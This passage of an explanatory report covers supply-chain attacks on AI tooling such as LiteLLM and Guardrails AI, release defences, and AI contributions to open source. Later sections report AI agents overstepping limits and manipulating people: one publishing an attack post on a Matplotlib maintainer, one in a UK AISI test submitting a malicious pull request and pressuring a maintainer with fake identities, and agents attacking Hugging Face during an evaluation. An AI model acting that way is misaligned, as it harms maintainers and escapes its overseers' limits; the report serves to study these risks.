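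LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00. The company replaced its credentials, brought in Google's Mandiant security team and published no new version until 30 March. It also compared its previous 20 PyPI releases with the code in its repository, and all matched. The same comparison would have exposed the two malicious versions if someone had made it before users installed them.

The harm is hard to measure. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reported that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines, but neither figure counts actual break-ins. The pipeline figure is also hard to reconcile with PyPI's 119,000 downloads, unless many pipelines shared a downloaded copy.

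Some evaluation tools were at risk through their dependencies. Integrity360, a security company, lists Opik and MLflow, which developers use partly to evaluate models, as depending on LiteLLM. Someone who installed either tool that morning could have received the malicious code without knowing that the tool used LiteLLM. The list does not show whether any of their users installed a bad version.

### The employee's token at Guardrails AI

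On 11 May, at about 6 pm Pacific time, an attacker published version 0.10.1 of Guardrails AI. Security researchers identified it as malicious within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project, according to the maintainers' advisory, which the vulnerability database OSV republished as *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026).

The maintainers explained the cause in a longer advisory, which Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* summarises. An attacker had stolen an employee's GitHub access token and used it to start automated jobs in several of the project's repositories. This exposed the credentials for publishing on PyPI.

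The maintainers told users to go back to version 0.10.0 and replace their credentials. Two days later, they cancelled all API keys for their own online services. A clean new version, 0.10.2, was available by early June, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026).

The first advisory lists anyone who installed the bad version on 11 May as affected. But 6 pm on 11 May in California was already 2 am on 12 May in London, so a European user who went by their local date could have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

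The maintainers found no evidence that user data had left through their own systems. This is only slightly reassuring, because malware normally sends stolen data to the attacker's servers. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry based on Google's analysis, describes the package as part of a worm that steals credentials and spreads to other packages the victim can publish. None of these advisories gives the number of downloads or victims.

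### LiteLLM's second compromise

LiteLLM said that after March it rebuilt its pipeline to run security scans in isolation, release from a separate repository, sign its container images and use trusted publishing, which removed the need for a long-lived PyPI credential. On 21 October, the company said, this pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the attack resulted from a mistake in May, when a file in a public repository exposed the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff soon removed the file and noted that the exposed keys needed cancelling, but they never cancelled the master key. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used it to enter the system and took the GitHub token that the agents used to open pull requests. That token had all the powers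 of the organisation's owner.

The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM's review rules blocked an attempt to change the release repository, but the owner's token let the attacker switch those rules off. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) found that secret-stealing jobs had run in LiteLLM's repository 11 days before the release.

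The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI's copies were frozen by 13:23, but the container images remained available until 14:20. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads, based on figures from the security company Wiz. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a related breach by 26 October.

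### How one theft leads to the next

These cases are part of a longer series of credential thefts. Malware on a developer's machine collects tokens for GitHub or PyPI, and the attackers use those tokens to put malware into more packages. According to Datadog Security Labs, the group TeamPCP had already attacked Trivy, the JavaScript registry npm and the security company Checkmarx when it reached LiteLLM, and three days later it compromised telnyx, a Python library for phone services. OSV also attributes the Guardrails AI release to this group and its worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, named after a worm that spread through npm in 2025. LiteLLM told its users that the same campaign produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and of the AI company Mistral's Python library on 11 May. Stolen tokens do not always lead to a malicious release. In September 2025, PyPI (2025) cancelled publishing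 tokens that attackers had taken from many projects' build pipelines, apparently before anyone had used them on PyPI. Australian police have charged two men alleged to be members of TeamPCP, but the thefts have continued. In November 2026, attackers published two versions of Microsoft Agent Framework that stole cloud and GitHub tokens, according to Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised*.

### Where each attack got in

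The table shows which of the four trust decisions failed in each attack. The last column covers both the project's own dependencies and its users' choices.

| Attack | Who may submit | Who may accept | Who may publish | Which outside software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz-utils, 2024 | Early patches did little harm | **Failed:** attacker had become a maintainer | **Failed:** attacker made the archives | **Failed:** distributions built from the altered archive |
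| Ultralytics, December 2024 | No malicious patch accepted | Bypassed | **Failed:** tampered cache, then an old token | **Failed** for users who installed at once |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No malicious patch accepted | Bypassed | **Failed:** stolen long-lived credentials | **Failed:** Trivy's version not fixed |
| Guardrails AI, May 2026 | No malicious patch accepted | Bypassed | **Failed:** credentials exposed by a stolen token | **Failed** for users who installed at once |
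| LiteLLM, October 2026 | No malicious patch accepted | **Failed:** owner's token overrode review | **Failed:** stolen tokens started and approved the release | **Failed** for users who installed at once |

In each of these attacks, the controls on who could publish a release failed. Only Jia Tan had gained trust by contributing, and he did so for more than two years before adding the backdoor to XZ Utils. Limiting newcomers' pull requests would not have stopped the malicious releases of LiteLLM or Guardrails AI.

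A stranger may still have started the chain of attacks that led to the one on LiteLLM. The CyberSec Guru's *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* traces the chain to a "pwn request" attack on Trivy on 27 February. A pwn request is a pull request that gets a project's pipeline to run a stranger's code with the project's own permissions, even if no maintainer accepts the change. The CyberSec Guru is a weak source for this, but the danger is real, and PyPI advises projects to avoid pipeline settings that let outsiders start privileged jobs. Projects can fix these settings without knowing who the outsiders are.

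Newcomers are also a danger to people choosing a dependency. Most malware on PyPI comes in newly created packages, some with names that imitate popular ones. People create about 700 to 800 new projects there every day, so a maintainer has good reason to check the age and history of an unfamiliar library. But that check would not have raised doubts about LiteLLM, which was well established.

The cases support checking software more than checking identity. The stolen accounts belonged to people whose identities nobody doubted. In March the malicious packages did not match LiteLLM's public code, and in October the attacker had pointed the release system at a different repository. Comparing each release with a build from the real repository could have exposed the tampering both times. The kernel's advice to keep signing keys on a smartcard also fits these cases, because it protects a known person's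 credential from theft.

### Attacks that nobody has found

The five attacks in the table were all detected, and attacks that use stolen credentials tend to be easy to detect because their malware reaches thousands of machines within hours and security companies look for the traces it leaves. But a patient insider can make one small change and then do nothing suspicious for months.

The table can't show how common insider attacks are, because nobody knows what share of each kind of attack is detected. If attackers carried out ten credential thefts and ten insider attacks in a year, and researchers found nine of the thefts but only one of the insider attacks, insiders would account for a tenth of the known attacks but half of the actual ones. Detection can depend on luck, as it did when Freund found the xz-utils backdoor five weeks after its release.

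Attacks on evaluation harnesses could be even harder to find, because a biased scorer can look like an ordinary bug. Wiz thought the October thefts fit a pattern in which criminals run AI services on stolen accounts and leave the victims to pay. Such criminals want credentials quickly, while someone trying to distort a safety test would have more reason to be patient. Safety projects should therefore protect their release credentials first, since attackers are clearly targeting them, but the projects still need people to review maintainers' changes to scoring code.

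### Pinning versions

Pinning a dependency means naming the exact version to install. LiteLLM's official container was unaffected in March because the company had pinned the software inside it. Users who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM were safe too.

A pin works best if it includes the file's hash, as a proper lock file does, because a version label can be moved to different code, as Trivy's users learned in March. LM Evaluation Harness's pipeline relied on version labels in August 2025. LiteLLM pinned all its GitHub steps after the attack.

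But pinned software also keeps its old bugs. In March, LiteLLM suggested pinning version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later release. It later disclosed a flaw in how its proxy server checked API keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Anyone who had stayed on 1.82.6 avoided the malicious releases but still had this flaw. They needed to upgrade to 1.83.7 or later, so somebody has to track security notices and test upgrades.

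In October, the attacker also published malicious container images, so choosing the container would not have been enough to protect users. Those who stayed on an earlier image avoided the malicious ones.

### Waiting before an upgrade

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore very recent releases, and gives three days as an example. A three-day cooldown would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases and the Guardrails AI one, since people noticed all of them within hours. It would also have kept out the malicious versions of telnyx, which were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, but it would have been too short to keep out the malicious xz-utils releases.

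A cooldown matters most for automated jobs. By PyPI's account, malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes on 24 March. Someone who installed the newest version once that day, at a random time, had roughly a one in ten chance of getting a malicious one, while a pipeline that installed it every hour was certain to get one.

If everyone waited, users like McMahon would discover problems later. But security companies would still examine new packages right away, and researchers found the Guardrails AI malware within about two hours.

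The more serious drawback of a cooldown is that it delays urgent fixes. On 15 October, Woollacott (2026) reported in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* that users should patch LiteLLM immediately. The malicious release came six days later. A three-day cooldown would have protected users from that release but left them exposed to the earlier flaws for up to three extra days. Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose updates, skip the cooldown for security fixes by default. This is a reasonable compromise, but it gives outsiders the least time to check the updates that people install fastest.

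AI may be making it more dangerous to delay upgrades. LiteLLM (2026) warned in October that attackers can use AI agents to work out from a published patch how to exploit a flaw before users have upgraded. The company now gives some organisations fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing the fixes. This gives those organisations time to upgrade safely, but everyone else waits longer for the fixes and may not know they need them.

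### Short-lived credentials

If LiteLLM had used trusted publishing in March, its pipeline would not have held a permanent PyPI token for the scanner to steal. Switching requires little more than the time to set it up. But PyPI supports trusted publishing from only four platforms, including GitHub and GitLab, and a project also has to delete its old tokens, as Ultralytics found.

LiteLLM's short-lived publishing credentials gave little protection in October, because whoever held the owner's GitHub token could control the approved pipeline. That token should have had narrower permissions, since the agents only needed to open pull requests. Cancelling the leaked key in May would have closed the route the attacker took, and would have taken less work than any of the other defences.

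### A second person's approval

A project can require one person to start a release and another to approve it. PyPI recommends an approval step, and LiteLLM had a strict one. An authorised engineer started each release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office approved it.

LiteLLM relaxed this rule in the week of the October attack because it wanted to publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could then start and approve a release, and the attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule anyway. Still, the decision shows that requiring approval slows down security fixes, so a company under pressure to publish them is tempted to weaken the requirement.

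Requiring a second person to approve each release takes more work when releases are frequent. UK AISI published ten versions of Inspect in 26 days, so a second person would have had to approve one every two or three days. The approval would add little unless that person compared the finished package with the reviewed code, which a program could mostly do for them. A project with one maintainer, such as xz-utils before Jia Tan, has no second person to approve releases.

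Limiting access to a few people can also slow the response to an incident. In October, malicious LiteLLM container images stayed online for almost an hour longer than the PyPI packages because staff had to wake the people who could remove them. A project could let more people withdraw a release than publish one, since a mistaken withdrawal is usually easier to fix than a malicious release.

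## What threat do growing AI contributions pose?

The attackers who published malicious versions of LiteLLM and Guardrails AI used stolen credentials, so nobody reviewed their changes. Most changes still go through review, but AI now writes more of them. A contributor could use AI to build a good record with very little work, and AI could both write and approve a change without a person checking it. Safety tools have an additional problem because models now help write the software that tests models.

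### How much code carries an AI label

Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, searched for explicit signs of AI in 589,798 commits from the repositories behind the most widely used open-source packages. The share of commits with such a sign rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

Nearly all the growth came from commits in which someone credited an AI tool, most often Claude Code. Commits under an AI agent's own name began and ended the year at about 0.4%, with a peak of 1.33%. This looks like a rise in AI-assisted contributions rather than AI-authored ones, but a credit line doesn't show whether the person read the code.

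Ten repositories accounted for about 41% of the labelled commits, and four-fifths of the active repositories had none.

The true share is higher, because many people don't label their AI work. *Agent or Human?* (2026), a study of how to recognise agents' commits, concludes that detection software can help reviewers decide what to look at first, but that only disclosure identifies which commits an agent wrote.

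### A hundred pull requests in two weeks

In February 2026, the security company Socket reported on a GitHub account called Kai Gritun. An AI agent ran the account, but nothing on GitHub disclosed this. In two weeks it opened 103 pull requests to 95 repositories, and maintainers merged some of them. There are no known reports of anything malicious in the merged work.

Those maintainers may have welcomed the fixes, but the concern is how the next project would interpret the account's record. At most eight of the 95 repositories could have received more than one pull request, so very few maintainers had dealt with the account more than once. Someone glancing at its profile would still have seen a busy contributor whose work several projects had accepted.

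Jia Tan's record was much deeper, with more than a year of work on xz-utils itself before Collin shared control. A list of small fixes merged into other projects would hardly have persuaded Collin.

The Kai Gritun account shows that building a record of contributions across many projects now takes little work. It doesn't show that the trust needed for the xz-utils attack has become easier to earn, because no project is known to have given the account any authority. AI could also reduce the work of contributing to one project for years, but no attacker is publicly known to have used it that way.

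A track record that takes little effort to build matters most where maintainers rely on other projects' judgement. Lamb, for example, favours contributors with a reasonable history elsewhere when deciding whose work to review at DataFusion. The account would have done worse under a rule that counted only work for the project itself. A personhood credential could have shown whether a person was behind the account, but not whether that person had read the patches.

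### The agent that attacked a reviewer

The same month, an agent put public pressure on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib. According to Willison (2026), the agent used an account called crabby-rathbun to open a pull request offering a possible small speed improvement, in response to an issue labelled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh closed the pull request, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him.

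The post complained that Shambaugh had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. As the headline indicates, Ars Technica pulled an article about the incident that contained quotes fabricated by AI.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and usually answered its messages about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it, but left the agent running for six more days.

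Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the post, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. The agent's research and long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have written them by hand, and it later published an apology. But nobody can verify the operator's account, and the only activity logs cover the agent's actions on GitHub. 404 Media warns that people often exaggerate what agents do by themselves, citing a social network for agents where much of the activity was clearly human.

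Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of independence matters little to the rest of us, because either way a personal attack now takes little effort to produce and is hard to trace. That seems right for maintainers. Somebody had to write the complaints that Collin dealt with from several accounts over a couple of months, whereas the Matplotlib operator, if the statement is true, did almost nothing.

Shambaugh also calls such attacks effective, but this case doesn't really support that. There is no sign that the post got the code accepted. Shambaugh also had colleagues and a widely read blog, and a tired maintainer working alone might have found it harder to refuse. The larger danger is that reviewers start accepting doubtful changes to avoid trouble, but one incident can't show whether they do.

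### When AI reviews AI-written code

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found fewer than a hundred public cases of AI tools reviewing AI-written pull requests in the first quarter of 2025, and roughly 80,000 in the third. In its data, which run to April 2026, 8.8% of the agent-written pull requests it identified had at least one AI review.

In about 84% of those cases, the product that wrote the change also reviewed it. The same model may not have done both, because one product can run several models. People may also have reviewed the changes, but the data covered only AI reviews.

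A patch that looks right and passes its tests is difficult for any reviewer. For example, the first version of the comma fix in the hypothetical harness passed its new test but misread "3,5".

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. The models could run the code and write their own tests, but couldn't see the official fix.

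| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort | Average cost per review, all efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

Across all settings, the models rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews (41%) and correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9%).

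In the public results the researchers used, about one in six patches that passed the original Django tests failed the stricter ones. Suppose a project receives 600 patches that pass its tests, and 100 of them are wrong. An automated reviewer that accepts 45% of the wrong patches and rejects 9% of the correct ones would let through 45 wrong patches and 455 correct ones. The share of wrong patches would fall from about 17% to 9%, but the project would also reject 45 correct patches. Such a tool would be useful to a human reviewer but would be a poor replacement for one.

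The test was deliberately hard because every patch had already passed the normal tests. AI reviewers probably catch cruder mistakes more often. The classification is also debatable, because for 32 of the 55 patches classified as wrong, the bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked. The same objection could apply to "3,5" if the report mentioned only thousands separators. Two of the researchers work for a company whose product uses AI review, so they had no obvious reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

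AI reviewers may also focus on less important issues. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) compared 2,000 AI reviews with a sample of human ones. In the AI reviews, the share of comments about security was 89.5% lower and the share about correctness was 42.6% lower, while the share about code design was much higher. When the AI did raise a security or correctness problem, engineers acted on it about as often as on a person's comment. A project can ask AI reviewers for the checks it cares about, as Inspect Evals does when Claude reviews entries for its register.

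### Do the author and reviewer miss the same faults?

If a model makes a mistake because it misunderstands something, another copy of that model may misunderstand it too. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't test this, because public records rarely show which model a product used or which changes contained faults. Smaller experiments give partial answers.

Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of work generated by Claude Opus 4.6, containing 150 planted errors. Ten were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. A fresh session of Claude and a session of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed the work and found partly different errors. Of the errors found by at least one of them, 41% were found by both.

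One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

The study was small, and Song excluded one set of Claude reviews because the records might not have been genuine model output. The errors were also planted rather than made by Claude, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model overlooks the mistakes it tends to make.

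In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked models to look for security flaws in 89 pieces of their own code that a formal checker had proved vulnerable. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable, so they could often see a fault in review that they had failed to avoid while writing. But every sample was vulnerable, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%.

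Review by a different model can make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, then a reviewer decided whether to keep or replace it without running any code.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by Codex GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
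| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex repaired three of Claude's wrong programs but broke 13 correct ones. Claude's review improved Codex's programs a lot, but they were still no better than the ones Claude wrote alone. Here too, the reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model. Both models are now out of date, and a contest problem is much simpler than a change to a large project, so the exact figures may not apply to current reviewers.

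A model might also favour its own code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's about 12 percentage points more often than a neutral model did. The preference disappeared once the researchers gave all the code the same style. Claude seems to have favoured its own code because it was well documented. It showed no preference for its own work over Gemini's, which was documented too.

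Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors.

None of these studies measures how often an AI author and an AI reviewer miss the same naturally occurring mistake in an open-source pull request. They suggest that a second capable model would catch some mistakes the first one missed, but that a project shouldn't count two approvals as two independent opinions.

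### The case that AI adds scrutiny

Supporters of AI review point out that small projects often had no review before. Collin, for example, worked alone for years. At less than ten cents per review, even a volunteer could afford to have a model read every change, including the maintainer's own.

AI can also search for bugs in code that people have already accepted. In the first week of a project with OpenAI, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits used OpenAI's models to examine 19 open-source projects. They found hundreds of bugs, opened 64 pull requests and filed 51 issues, according to the company's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Few maintainers could have paid for that much expert help.

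Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code before anyone can merge it. The company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Its earlier checks had presumably missed those bugs. The figure is Anthropic's own and doesn't show how many false alarms its engineers would have had to read.

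Trail of Bits admits that models produce a "firehose" of findings, which maintainers have to sort into real flaws and convincing false ones. Its own engineers could help with the sorting during the project. A maintainer working alone has to do all of it and may have less time for pull requests.

AI review clearly helps when it adds to a person's review or when nobody would otherwise have looked at the change. But a busy maintainer may read a change less carefully after seeing that an AI approved it. Small projects could gain the most from AI review, but they are also the most tempted to rely on it alone.

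### Models helping to test models

Inspect Evals has instructions that let a coding agent find a failing test, write a fix and submit it as a pull request. In another workflow, Claude Code writes short throwaway programs that search an evaluation's transcripts for problems. A person can use the results to judge whether the evaluation worked properly, so AI-written code may influence that judgement even if it never enters the repository.

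*Fit testing AI benchmarking* is a new contributor's account of using AI to add a test of models' moral reasoning to Inspect Evals, which still accepted new evaluations then. The contributor, an experienced iOS programmer who had never worked with Claude Code before, took less than three weeks. Jay, head of technology and standards at Inspect Evals, confirmed having reviewed the pull request. This is how the project's rules are supposed to work, with a skilled person writing the contribution with AI and a named person checking it.

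It is not clear how typical that is, because there seems to be no public figure for the share of AI-credited commits in Inspect, Inspect Evals or any other named safety tool. Nesbitt reports a share of 2.57% for the Python repositories in the sample over the whole year, but those repositories include all kinds of software.

Instruction files for agents don't reliably show whether a repository receives AI-assisted commits either. Of the 353 repositories where Nesbitt found such files, 125 had no labelled AI commit all year. As of May 2026, the Inspect Evals contribution guide did not ask people to label AI-assisted commits, so even a careful count of labels there could miss many of them.

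AI authorship matters more in an evaluation harness than in most software because the author may also be one of the models under test. Suppose a model writes the number scorer in the hypothetical harness and tests it only on the formats it normally uses, such as "1250" and "1,250". Another model that writes "1 250", as many Europeans do, might then lose points for correct answers. The scorer would favour the model that wrote it, even without any attempt to cheat. A human author could make the same mistake, but a human's habits would be less likely to match those of a model under test.

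### Mistakes, deception and disobedient models

Plenty of evidence shows that AI makes ordinary mistakes in code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that AI-written security patches often repeated a few known types of weakness, and that projects merged many of the flawed patches. Reviewers missed these weaknesses but rejected other patches over minor issues.

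AI-written code isn't always worse, though. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared probable AI-written code to similar human code. The structure was much the same, and the differences in security depended on the programming language. Evaluation tools contain scoring errors, but nobody has published a count of how many came from AI.

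There is much less evidence of people using AI contributions to deceive maintainers. Kai Gritun's operator let maintainers assume they were dealing with a person, but is not known to have used this to do harm. Shambaugh's 20% estimate for a deliberate attack is an informed guess. Maintainers in the slop study rarely suspected malice, though they would have missed a well-disguised attack. No public case shows a person using AI-written contributions to get a harmful change accepted into a safety tool.

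The clearest case of a model misbehaving towards an open-source project happened during a safety test. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 attempts at simulated hacking exercises with seven models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Investigators found 19 unauthorised actions across ten of those attempts. IT Brief UK reports that 17 were linked to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was running without its safety filters, and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

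One agent submitted a malicious pull request to a real public project, then created fake identities and pressured a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

This resembles the pressure on Collin, and an AI agent produced it within a few days at most. It also came through the newcomer's route, where an ordinary review stopped it. But the agent went beyond its permitted targets to solve a hacking challenge that UK AISI had set the models, which is different from a coding assistant secretly damaging its user's work. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes how agents from OpenAI also attacked the AI company Hugging Face that month while trying to do well on an evaluation.

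In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would secretly sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. They found no confirmed case. The result is reassuring about those models in that setting, but newer models have come out since, and the study simulated an AI lab rather than an open-source project.

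### What would change these assessments

Contribution records that take little effort to build would become a much more serious worry if an undisclosed agent gained commit or release rights, even if it did nothing harmful with them. It would also help to know whether maintainers judged each of Kai Gritun's fixes on its merits or were influenced by the account's earlier merges. The record would have mattered little in the first case, but the second would give other projects more reason to ignore such records. To study pressure on maintainers, researchers could ask them whether they have ever accepted a change because they feared a public attack.

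Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose adding known faults to realistic pull requests and comparing AI reviewers that use the same model that wrote the code, a related model or an unrelated one. The test should also include mistakes the writing model made on its own, because planted faults may differ from the ones it tends to miss. If unrelated models caught many more of those mistakes, a safety project would have a good reason to require one as a reviewer. Otherwise, it could choose the reviewer that catches the most faults with the fewest false alarms.

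Safety projects could reduce some of the uncertainty about their own code by labelling AI-assisted commits and recording which changes later caused scoring errors. If AI-assisted changes had no higher error rate than others, the projects could concentrate on reviewing scoring code well, whoever wrote it. If a model were confirmed to have secretly changed a safety tool, projects would need stricter controls at once, including a human check of every AI-written change to a scorer or sandbox. More tests that found no sabotage would be reassuring, especially if they used current models that couldn't tell they were being tested.
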